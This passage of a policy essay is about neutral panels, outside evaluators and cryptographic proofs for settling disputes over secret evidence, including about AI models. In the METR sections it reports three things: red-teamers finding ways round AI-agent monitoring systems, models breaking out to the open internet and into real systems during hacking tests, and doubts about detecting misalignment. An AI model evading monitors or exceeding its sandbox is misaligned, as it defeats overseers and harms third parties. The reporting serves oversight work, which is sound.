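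The five reviewers were Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman. They were well qualified, and Tuchman had led the IBM team behind DES, the standard American cipher of the time. But the government had chosen them, and Denning was a prominent defender of the Clipper plan. They studied the design and the NSA's evaluation of it, and ran some tests themselves. They first met in late June and published an interim report in late July.

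The panel considered whether an attacker could break Skipjack by trying every possible key or by finding a mathematical shortcut. Skipjack keys had 80 bits and DES keys had 56. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every Skipjack key would take 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as long as trying every DES key. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to that of breaking DES in 1993. The panel saw no significant risk of a mathematical shortcut, and added that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping the design secret.

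The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, which let others check the panel's conclusions. Within a year, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had published a shortcut that worked against 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, the repeated steps that scramble a message. The attack did not extend to the full cipher, so the panel's answer on shortcuts held up, though by an uncomfortably small margin. Its estimate of key length became less useful as practical advice. By the early 2010s, the US standards agency, NIST, no longer considered 80-bit keys strong enough to protect government data.

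Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had already found another problem with the Clipper system in 1994. A user could keep the benefit of Skipjack's encryption while preventing the police from getting the key. Each chip sent a block of data that identified it and let the police recover the key for that call. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep generating false blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average on the device Blaze tested.

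Blaze's discovery did not contradict the panel's report, because he had not broken the cipher. The panel had warned that Skipjack was only one part of a larger system and had promised a report on the rest, which does not seem to have appeared. Anyone who read the July report as an assessment of Clipper as a whole would have been misled. An AI developer could similarly advertise a favourable review of a filter when the weakness lay in the software that selects which conversations go through it.

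### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified information and had worked out the design from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret even if a private citizen works it out.

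Both sides had eminent scientists. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, supported the government and said important parts of the article were not public. Scientists on the magazine's side thought a competent physicist could find or deduce them. The magazine's lawyers got clearance to read the secret evidence, but Morland and the editors refused clearance because it would have restricted what they could write.

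Judge Robert Warren reportedly offered to let a panel of experts mediate the dispute over the technical passages. The government was willing, but the magazine rejected the offer as negotiating over censorship. Warren then blocked publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide to the bomb, but thought it might help a country build one sooner. He reasoned that blocking the article by mistake would harm free speech, but allowing it by mistake might contribute to nuclear war.

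In May, a researcher found a report containing similar secrets, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at the government's Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Warren kept his order in place. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in its November issue.

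Bethe and the magazine's scientists disagreed partly about facts that a neutral panel could have checked. The panel could have listed the article's main technical claims, marked which were correct, and searched libraries for each one. With luck, it would have found the Los Alamos report before Warren ruled. Estimating how much time the article might save a foreign weapons programme would have been harder, because that depended on what the country already knew. And no physicist could have told Warren how much risk of nuclear war justifies censoring a magazine. The editors' refusal of mediation makes more sense given that mediators seeking a compromise would probably have proposed cuts without first deciding who was right.

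### The 2026 review of an attack on lattice cryptography

A recent panel reviewed work by a withheld AI model. In November 2026 Anthropic had results from unreleased Claude models about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. The most important result was a new quantum attack on the type of problem that underlies the standards.

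The panel began rather informally. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT hosted a closed meeting where researchers discussed the work, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of the Swiss university EPFL had founded an initiative to coordinate AI companies, NIST and academics. Drake also said, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), that about 20 specialists met at MIT and that Anthropic then sent out roughly 26 results.

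The public learned of the Cryptography Incident Review Group on the last weekend of November from a post by Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that Weis called the group independent and "not an Anthropic group". Its website listed 21 members, including Vaikuntanathan, Fenzi and Chiesa, all serving in a personal capacity. The website did not explain how the group chose what to review or whether it had any formal authority.

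The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's papers. Several members had received the results two weeks earlier, on 16 November. The group concluded that the attack did not threaten the standards as people use them now. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and attacks needing far fewer operations were already hopelessly impractical.

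The attack matters because, as the blocks that make up a lattice get larger, it becomes harder much more slowly than experts had expected. The standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks for greater security, which makes the attack far harder. The group expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether that would ever endanger a real system. It recommended continuing to adopt the standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

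The members could assess the attack without access to the model because a mathematical argument can be checked on paper. They used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the computing resources it would need. Three researchers who had seen the unpublished paper separately told NPR that the attack was completely impractical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). NPR, which disclosed that it receives financial support from Anthropic, gave the requirement as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, whereas the group's statement gives it in operations. To avoid such discrepancies, a panel should publish its conclusions in its own words.

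The group could not do the same for what the model had failed to find. It reported that Anthropic "said it found no improvement" in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. As with a failed capability test, this means little unless readers know how much effort went into the search. The group seems to have recognised the problem, because it asked AI companies to share what they had attempted, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had put into each.

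It was also only partly independent. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, had helped design both standards, and others had spent years on lattice cryptography, so they had some reason to reassure the public about it. But they also had the right knowledge, and they called for alternatives based on other mathematics, which went against that interest.

Secrecy also caused problems. Drake told an interviewer that too many people had seen the results and discussed them on Slack, an ordinary office chat service. Anthropic postponed publication twice, from 25 to 30 November, while rumours spread that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption. Basis Desk reports that the organisers want to set up a permanent successor, ideally an independent non-profit.

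According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic published these papers so that outside researchers could check them. Anthropic and OpenAI have handled a more pressing set of discoveries differently. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said they had told the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public, but didn't mention any outside panel that had checked this. Withholding the methods is sensible while companies are still replacing the affected systems, but a small panel could have read the findings under the same restrictions and told the public whether it agreed that there was no immediate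 threat.

### The panel Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to set up

Private companies can also write an expert panel into a contract. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was for years set to lose some of its rights once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's own board was to decide when that had happened, even though Microsoft had a great deal to lose. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one.

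The announcement did not name the experts or explain who would choose them, what they would see or what standard they would apply. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A panel would first have had to decide which work counts, whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages, and how often a system may fail. The Information reported in 2024 that an earlier agreement between the companies used a different test, the ability to generate $100 billion in profits. An accountant could apply that test more easily than a computer scientist could, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence.

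The panel appears to have lost its main purpose before it made any rulings. In April 2026 the companies revised their agreement so that OpenAI's payments, now subject to a total cap, would continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. A fixed date was easier to write into a contract than a definition of AGI and left much less room for dispute.

### Giving a panel a question about an AI model

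If the model is withheld, the judge or the parties should write a narrow question of fact that names the version and the threshold before they choose the panel. The parties should also agree on what follows from each answer, because otherwise the loser will say the question was wrong.

Members should examine the raw evidence separately before either side briefs them. Suppose each of three experts has a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw in a test. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If they all start from an agency's summary that omits the flaw, the chance could be close to 100 per cent. The Skipjack panel relied partly on the NSA's own evaluation because it lacked the time to do otherwise, and METR's reviews of AI companies depend to a similar extent on what the developer supplies.

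The panel should report which evidence it saw, what it took on trust and which parts of the system it did not examine. It should also include any dissent and name a date or event after which its answer lapses. For a cipher, the event might be the discovery of a better attack. For an AI model, it could be a new version, a change to the filters or the release of a tool that makes the model more capable.

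A narrow question also saves time. The lattice group needed two weeks and the Skipjack panel about five weeks, but the breast implant panel, which had to review research from several fields of medicine, took about two years. If a panel took two years to review an AI model, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the panel reported.

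## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators sometimes read secret safety evidence without a lawsuit or a convened expert panel, because the AI company gives them access. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the closest existing practice to having a neutral party examine the evidence about a withheld model. METR published two investigations sixteen days apart, and Anthropic had different powers over each.

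### Two investigations on different terms

In August, Anthropic released its *Risk Report* (2026), in which it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. These included Model 2, the internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. METR read a fuller, private version of the report.

METR's first investigation, published on 20 October, dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked from the internal report alone and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text, but did neither. The reviewers adjusted some wording after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

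Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models could not yet do enough damage, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Reading the secret evidence did not change their view of the overall risk, but examples missing from the public version made them think that the company monitored its models less well than outsiders would suppose.

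The second investigation was much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. This matters for safety because a model that helps build its successor could shorten the time available to test the successor and improve its safeguards. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

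| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catastrophe caused by misaligned models | How fast Anthropic is improving its models |
| Evidence | The internal risk report | The private risk report, internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Veto and redaction | Redaction of non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

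Anthropic removed far more from the second document, but the second set of terms is better for the public. Suppose a company can veto publication, commissions ten reviews, and blocks the two that go badly. Readers see eight favourable reviews and don't know the other two exist. If the company instead has a right to redact, and there is a duty or right to disclose that text was removed, readers at least know where to be suspicious.

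Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used a veto in this way, and it has let METR publish harsh verdicts. In May METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and imprecise questions. But readers could not have known from the published reviews alone whether harsher ones had gone unpublished.

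### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the larger assessment. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal figures on test scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used for training. It also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

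In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that METR learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. These dates were useful evidence because they put a model the company never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. An outsider who watches only public launches would miss any progress between them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

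The main public evidence is a score that combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

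Including other developers' models also changes the comparison, lowering the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. An estimate of 1.1 would mean the pace has hardly changed, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic now makes almost three years of earlier progress in one. Readers cannot narrow that range much with the public figures, and METR also relied on evidence it could not show them.

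METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one of its researchers thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

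The team examined records and talked to people. It did not run the unreleased models, and Brinsa reports that the team had not asked to. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Records may be better evidence about the pace of research than a few weeks of testing, but they would be a poor substitute for testing when the claim is that a model can break into a network.

METR has had more direct access in other work. In its four-company pilot earlier in the year, it was able to use the companies' most capable internal models and see their raw chains of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers). One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A neutral party deciding a dispute about safeguards would need that kind of access as well as the records.

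### The public wording and the private estimate

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. A test saturates when models score too close to the maximum for it to register further improvement.

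The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

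Both versions are consistent with an estimate of 1.97. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so a reader would have been wrong to take "not yet" as reassurance. The companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

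METR's later finding that progress had roughly doubled does not by itself contradict the public wording, because the two figures measure different things. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. If the company is moving at twice its old speed and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, then without that extra help it would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives about 1.7, which is less than two. (The true figure would be somewhat higher, since AI was already giving some help in the earlier period.)

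An adjudicator with only the two published numbers might therefore have wrongly accused Anthropic of contradicting itself and missed the real omission, which METR found because it could read the private text.

### The redactions

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most persuasive. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the evidence that stayed secret: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

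The table works somewhat like the gist in a British closed hearing. Readers learn what the missing evidence is about, but that does not help them much. For example, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important conclusion for a government deciding how quickly to act, but Anthropic's cuts included the details about bottlenecks.

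METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put it together. A second expert with different assumptions is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, so the redactions did more harm here than they would have if the evidence had clearly supported one answer.

According to METR, Anthropic said it was redacting confidential details that rivals could use to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy on scaling up its models, publicly defended the redactions. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

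This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy because, if rapid AI-driven research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would increase the danger. But the same cuts also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company alone decided what to remove. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, whereas it had judged the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report reasonable on the whole. In a lawsuit, a judge could read each passage and ask what a competitor would learn from it. Anthropic and METR could get a similar check by agreeing in advance that a retired judge, advised by a technical expert from neither side, would settle disputed redactions.

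On 27 November a committee of the UK Parliament asked for the full text. British parliamentary committees can formally demand papers, but they have little power to punish a refusal, especially by a company based abroad. They can also publish what they receive. In 2018 a House of Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the founder of an app company who was visiting London, and published many of them even though a Californian court had sealed them.

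Anthropic would therefore have good reason to offer the committee a reading room instead of a copy. With expert help, members could judge whether METR's conclusions followed from its evidence and whether the redactions were wider than necessary. They would still have to trust the underlying figures, as METR mostly did.

### Who controls the access

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. It accepted free tokens, the units by which companies charge for using their models, and used most of them to analyse data. It has other funding, and METR's *Updates* record that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

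Financial independence is valuable, but it does not give METR access to Anthropic's records. Anthropic decides whom to admit, and it may not readmit an evaluator that offends it. METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Companies need not make threats to create this pressure, because an evaluator planning next year's work can see which sentences would cause trouble.

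A company can also influence an investigation by narrowing it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the investigation, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good practical reason, but a party to a lawsuit would have to persuade a judge before withdrawing from such an inspection. METR had nobody to appeal to and could only tell its readers what had happened.

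Staff also move between evaluators and developers, because few people have the necessary skills. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Those are sensible precautions, though a court would probably have replaced the person if the other side had objected.

METR's control over the wording also varies between its reports. For a summary of its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the result. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests. That may be enough to catch an obvious mistake, but it is far less than the months that the engineers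 in the Toyota case spent with Toyota's code.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It wanted outsiders to understand its systems almost as well as it does, and to publish reasoned conclusions where the evidence had to stay private. It wrote that evaluators should have expertise and should not own shares in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions.

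The company named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks. Accenture is a large consulting firm. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a business partnership that included training about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than METR does. A court choosing a neutral expert would want to know how much the partnership is worth.

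Access of this kind can improve a company's own investigations, even when the outside evaluators don't find the problem themselves. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had reached the open internet during hacking tests and broken into real systems. Assembling transcripts for METR in August led its staff to notice a group that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

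### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees willing to answer questions. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

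The three researchers rejected that account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, they said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's job, and he could still have shared something he was not allowed to share. To decide between the accounts, a neutral person would need the messages, the policies and the agreement that governed METR's access. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had fired other people for similar breaches unrelated to safety. Most of that evidence belongs to OpenAI, so outsiders have no good basis for choosing a side.

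OpenAI did let METR publish unflattering findings soon afterwards. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and had found several ways round it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes.

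But even if every dismissal was justified, employees who read about them may be afraid to give an evaluator more than the briefest answers. An access agreement can reduce that fear by naming the employees who may speak to the evaluator and the subjects they may discuss. It should also protect them from punishment for honest answers within those limits. The evaluator could keep its own record of each conversation and, if the company later accuses an employee of exceeding the limits, show it to whoever decides the case.

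### From a review to a ruling

METR's assessment was not a ruling, because nobody had agreed on a question whose answer would settle a dispute, no opponent took part, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result. Three proposals and promises would move this kind of work closer to adjudication in different ways.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company supplies. At level 2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the whole company instead of one model. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

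METR's autumn work seems to fall between the first two levels. METR had unusually deep access to private data, but it investigated only one subject and relied largely on the company's figures. Three of the paper's dozens of authors work at METR, so they helped define the standard that people may use to judge their employer.

The levels would help an adjudicator decide how much weight to give an audit. A level 2 audit may be enough to settle a disagreement about how to interpret honest data, but not an accusation that the developer hid a test, because an auditor at that level cannot rule that out. A court can partly make up for this with its legal powers, since an engineer who lies under oath about the test risks prosecution for perjury, while one who misleads METR may only damage a working relationship. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs that would let outsiders check some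 results without trusting the company.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues also want them to disclose their financial relationships, and want people to wait before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the board that the United States created in 2002 to oversee company accountants after the energy firm Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company and another $27 million from consulting for it.

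Under the proposal, a company's directors and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a redacted version or a summary. A regulator could then have checked METR's reasoning without relying on Anthropic's goodwill, though the argument over Anthropic's redactions would not have ended. The company could correct factual errors before publication, but the paper's summary describes no equivalent right to respond for someone who thinks the model is more dangerous than the auditor does.

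An audit at any of these levels binds nobody unless a law or contract attaches consequences to it. The Great American AI Act, a bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, would do so. Hadfield explains in the Washington Examiner that private independent verification organisations would test the most powerful models, monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That centre would decide how much risk is acceptable, together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Hadfield helped devise the idea and supports the bill.

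Sensibly, a public body would make the value judgement and a technical body would answer the factual question. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

The court's part would matter most in a contested case. A judge asked for an injunction normally hears from both sides, so the developer could challenge the verifier's methods and cross-examine its staff. A protective order could keep trade secrets and working jailbreaks out of public view. Because the verifier would have examined the model before the lawsuit began, the court would not have to find an expert and negotiate access while a dangerous product was on sale. But if the judge deferred heavily to the verifier, that earlier examination would largely decide the case, however good the hearing was.

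Some disputes might never reach the court, because an attorney general could decide not to sue, and people who thought a verifier had been too lenient would apparently have to persuade one to sue. A power to block deployment may also be of little use against a model that a company keeps for its own staff, depending on how the law defines deployment. If the claim rested on a classified test, the developer might still be unable to see the evidence.

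The most immediate change comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on 29 September. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026.

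The accord could spread outside review to companies that have had little of it. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work a month before they know what to measure those controls against. Developers will hire their own auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, a developer that dismisses its auditor after a bad report may be breaking a promise but not the law. Before signing a contract, an auditor should therefore settle who receives the full findings, which redactions it may disclose and what happens to its report if the company ends the work early.

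## Proving a test result without revealing the model

An outside auditor has to see a developer's secrets, and everyone else has to take the auditor's word. Cryptography can largely avoid both problems when the evidence is a test result. It lets a developer prove that a particular model gave particular answers without showing anyone the weights, and the other side can check the proof itself.

Suppose the hospital chain and the developer of the withdrawn model agree to measure how often the model gives a usable answer to a banned request. The hospital chain worries that the developer will test a different model or misreport the score.

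### Fixing the model in advance

A cryptographic commitment prevents the developer from switching models. It works like a sealed envelope in the court's safe: nobody can read the contents, and the developer cannot change them. To make one, the developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Altering a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights. (If the secret were short enough to guess, such as a test score, the developer would add a long random number before hashing it.)

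The commitment should also cover the filters, the settings and any standing instructions that the developer adds to users' conversations. Otherwise the developer could commit to the right weights but run the test with a stricter filter than the one applied to users.

### A chip that signs the result

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that hides a program and its data from everyone, including the machine's owner. The developer loads the model and an agreed test program into the enclave. The chip hashes both, runs the test and signs a report with a secret key that the manufacturer put there. Anyone can verify the signature, which only the chip should be able to produce. If the hashes in the report match the agreed program and the developer's commitment, the hospital knows that the committed model earned the reported score.

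An enclave can also hide the hospital's prompts from the developer, which is useful if they include jailbreaks the hospital wants to reuse. In principle, an intelligence agency could test a private model with classified prompts without either side seeing the other's secrets. But the agency would have to agree, because a court could not use the enclave to get around a valid state secrets claim.

The weak point is the chip. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the consultancy noze, this kind of signed report is available now, but the protection promised for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers published one such attack, TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. With a stolen key, a developer could sign any score it liked. The developer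 should therefore not be alone with the machine during the test. A neutral custodian could guard the machine on the developer's premises.

### A proof that needs no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend wants to prove that their colours differ without naming the colours. The man puts the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

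Proofs about AI models use the same kind of random checking. A model produces an answer through billions of additions and multiplications. The developer commits to a record of these steps, encoded so that one false step would cause errors in much of the record, and the checker tests the record at a few random points. In modern versions, a hash function chooses the points, so the developer can write the whole proof alone and the hospital can check it later.

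| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the court has to trust | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Extra computing | Usually little | Dozens of times the normal amount, at best |
| Can it hide the weights from the hospital? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it hide the prompts from the developer? | Yes | Not by itself, because the developer has to run them |

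### The proposal to use these proofs in court

In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), Kenneth Bamberger, Ran Canetti, Shafi Goldwasser, Rebecca Wexler and Evan Zimmerman introduced lawyers to zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser had helped invent in 1985. They observed that people in trade secret cases often have to either reveal too much or give up their evidence.

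In their simplest example, a company accuses a rival of stealing its customer list. The company commits to its list without revealing it, the rival reveals its own, and the company proves that the two share, say, 400 names. The roles can be reversed, or both lists can stay hidden if the parties use secure multiparty computation, which calculates a joint result from secrets that each side keeps to itself. The court would choose among these arrangements because they differ in whose secrets they expose. In an AI dispute, the third could hide both the weights and the prompts, but it would be extremely slow for a large model.

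In a dispute over whether a program was stolen, an expert writes a test of similarity without seeing either program, and so learns no secrets that could cause trouble in a later job. The court still has to decide whether any similarity amounts to theft.

The evidence must be digital and unambiguous, and the parties must agree beforehand on the exact statement to prove. For example, they could use "the model gave a usable answer to at most one of these 1,000 requests", but "the model is reasonably safe" would be too vague.

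Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks. Parties who commit to a badly designed test may find it hard to correct, so they need a procedure for reopening the agreement. People who see less of the evidence also make fewer accidental discoveries. The New York DNA program FST illustrates why this second drawback is serious. The article sketches a zero-knowledge procedure for a similar program that has a legitimate reason to be kept secret. But a proof that FST had calculated a result correctly would have been valid even with the undisclosed function that Nathaniel Adams found by reading the code.

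*Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for investigators to prove claims about secret software while keeping the software hidden. Three of the same researchers and a fourth have built a working prototype that does this for criminal cases.

An American court could probably admit such a proof without a new law. Federal evidence rules already let a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process gives accurate results. A cryptographer could explain the process, and the other side could cross-examine that witness without learning the weights.

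### From small models to 400 billion parameters

Until recently, this took too much computation to be practical for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model. The same month, *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reported benchmarks on models with about 250,000 and 125 million parameters (individual weights).

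By August, a newcomer called Attestable had reported a speed of 53 tokens (fragments of text) per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. But noze noted that outsiders could not repeat the benchmark or review the method.

The largest published result is in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026). Provable inference means running a trained model and attaching a proof that the answer came from a committed model. The paper's system, FlashProve, works on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve is faster partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of those parameters per token.

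Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights. One H100 can then prove about 110 tokens a second, which takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

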